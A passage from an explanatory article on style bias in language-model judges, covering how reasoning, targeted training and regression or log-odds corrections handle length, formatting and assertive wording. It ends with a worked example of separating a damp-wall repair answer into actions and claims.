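There is weaker evidence that reasoning also reduces the influence of style. When another model padded the worse answers, the reasoning judge scored 83 percent and the other judge scored 74 percent. The paper calls this measure both consistency and accuracy. If it is accuracy, the reasoning judge may have scored higher only because it was already more accurate. On hard chat questions, the reasoning judge scored 79 percent on the original answers and 72 percent with padding, while the other judge scored 60 and 59 percent. This comparison is rough because the padded set covered only some of the questions, but it does not suggest that padding affected the reasoning judge less. The researchers did not test assertive wording. In EMBER, reasoning before judging sometimes increased the penalty for hedges.

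*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested assertiveness by having a model make the worse answer in each pair more assertive and the better one less so, then measuring how often correct verdicts became wrong. The rate was 6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10 percent for o4-mini and 12 percent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 35 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper attributes the low rates to reasoning. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which the paper does not list among its reasoning judges, had a rate of 9 percent, so general ability may explain much of the difference.

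Training a model to judge doesn't by itself make it resistant. Prometheus-7B, an open model trained for evaluation, reversed 68 percent of its correct verdicts in the same test. The training examples probably matter more. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* therefore added the cues to rejected answers and trained judges to keep rejecting those answers. For judges that write a verdict, the method uses reinforcement learning. For reward models, it uses contrastive learning, which teaches a model to separate good examples from bad ones. The paper reports that this reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' general ability.

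If assertive wording appears mainly in the rejected answers in a judge's training data, the judge may learn to penalize it. Training data that includes right and wrong answers both with and without assertive wording would avoid this. *FairJudge* (2026) instead rewards a judge for giving the same verdict however it is asked. This helps reduce contradictions between scores and comparisons, but a judge could still consistently favor assertive text.

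Both methods need training data and a model the developer can modify, though the modified judge takes no more compute to run. The best training data for forecasts would be recorded outcomes of advice given in varied wording, but few such records exist yet.

### Correcting the score afterwards

A developer can also leave the judge alone and estimate how much of a score comes from style. Soumik cites one well-known correction of this kind, the length-controlled win rates that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. The simplest version for scores is a regression with one style term:

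score = a + d × B + b × L

L is the answer's length in hundreds of words. B is 1 for answers by assistant B and 0 for answers by assistant A. The regression estimates a, which is a starting level, b, which is the number of points that go with each extra 100 words, and d, which is assistant B's lead at equal length. Suppose a judge gives these average scores, with equally many answers in each row:

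| Assistant | Length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 6.0 |
| A | 200 words | 7.0 |
| B | 200 words | 7.2 |
| B | 300 words | 8.2 |

For both assistants, 100 extra words go with one extra point, so b is 1. At 200 words, B leads by 0.2, so d is 0.2. The plain averages are 6.5 and 7.7, a lead of 1.2 for B, and the regression attributes 1 point of that lead to length. The regression can correct for formatting instead if L is 1 for an answer with a list and 0 for one without.

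The correction is right if the extra words are padding. But if the longer answers explain how to check the gutter, and this is worth the full point to the user, then B's lead of 1.2 is real and the regression has removed most of it. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can distinguish padding from useful advice.

Rewrites can separate the effect of length from the effect of extra steps. If the developer pads some answers without adding steps and finds that the judge gives 0.3 more points per 100 added words, only those 0.3 points are a style effect. Subtracting them leaves B with a lead of 0.9. This method requires more rewrites and judgments, whereas the plain regression takes almost no extra work once the scores exist.

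A single coefficient also works only if the effect is the same across tasks. In Soumik's test, GPT-4o's preference for formatting was +0.40 on factual questions and −0.15 on coding, though each figure comes from only 20 comparisons. An average correction would be too small for factual questions and in the wrong direction for coding.

For forecasts, correcting the log odds is better because it keeps the result between 0 and 100 percent. Suppose controlled rewrites show that assertive wording multiplies a judge's odds by 1.5 when it should have no effect. A forecast of 60 percent has odds of 1.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives even odds, or 50 percent. If hedges do predict mistakes, the correction should remove only the part of the effect that the assistant's record doesn't justify.

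### The damp wall with several remedies combined

Suppose an assistant writes, "Sealing paint will definitely fix this, and the National Damp Standards Board recommends it. The leak has stopped, so brush on two coats. If the damp returns, look for a leak." A developer could combine several of the remedies to predict what would happen if someone followed this advice. It is an inference that the combination would work, because researchers tested its parts on other tasks.

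The first step is to separate the advice into parts, so that the judge reads the actions and facts without the tone.

| Part of the advice | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "will definitely fix this" | Leave out |
| Brush on two coats | Keep as the first action |
| If the damp returns, look for a leak | Keep as the second action |
| The leak has stopped | Keep as an unconfirmed claim |
| The board recommends the paint | Leave out unless a search confirms it |

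The judge then lists the evidence that the leak has stopped before giving a probability. A rule like the one in Proof-Before-Preference would require it to quote something from the user's description, such as a recent repair to the gutter. If it finds only the assistant's claim, the developer can see that the forecast depends on that claim.

Next, the judge estimates how likely the wall is to be dry or damp if the leak has stopped, and how likely each is if the leak continues. A base rate from similar walls would help. With the earlier figures, a 40 percent chance that the leak has stopped gives a 40 percent chance of a dry wall.

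The developer runs the hedged version through the same steps. If both versions produce the same list of actions and claims, the judge receives the same text, and the forecasts can differ only by chance. If the lists differ, either the advice differed in substance or the first step introduced an error, and a person can check which. This procedure takes several model calls per answer. A version with fewer calls would keep the original text, forecast each wording separately and correct the odds with a coefficient from controlled rewrites.

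Neither version protects against a false claim about the leak, because that claim is part of the advice's substance. The developer can run the forecast with and without the claim. If the forecast changes from 40 to 65 percent, the user should check the gutter before buying paint.
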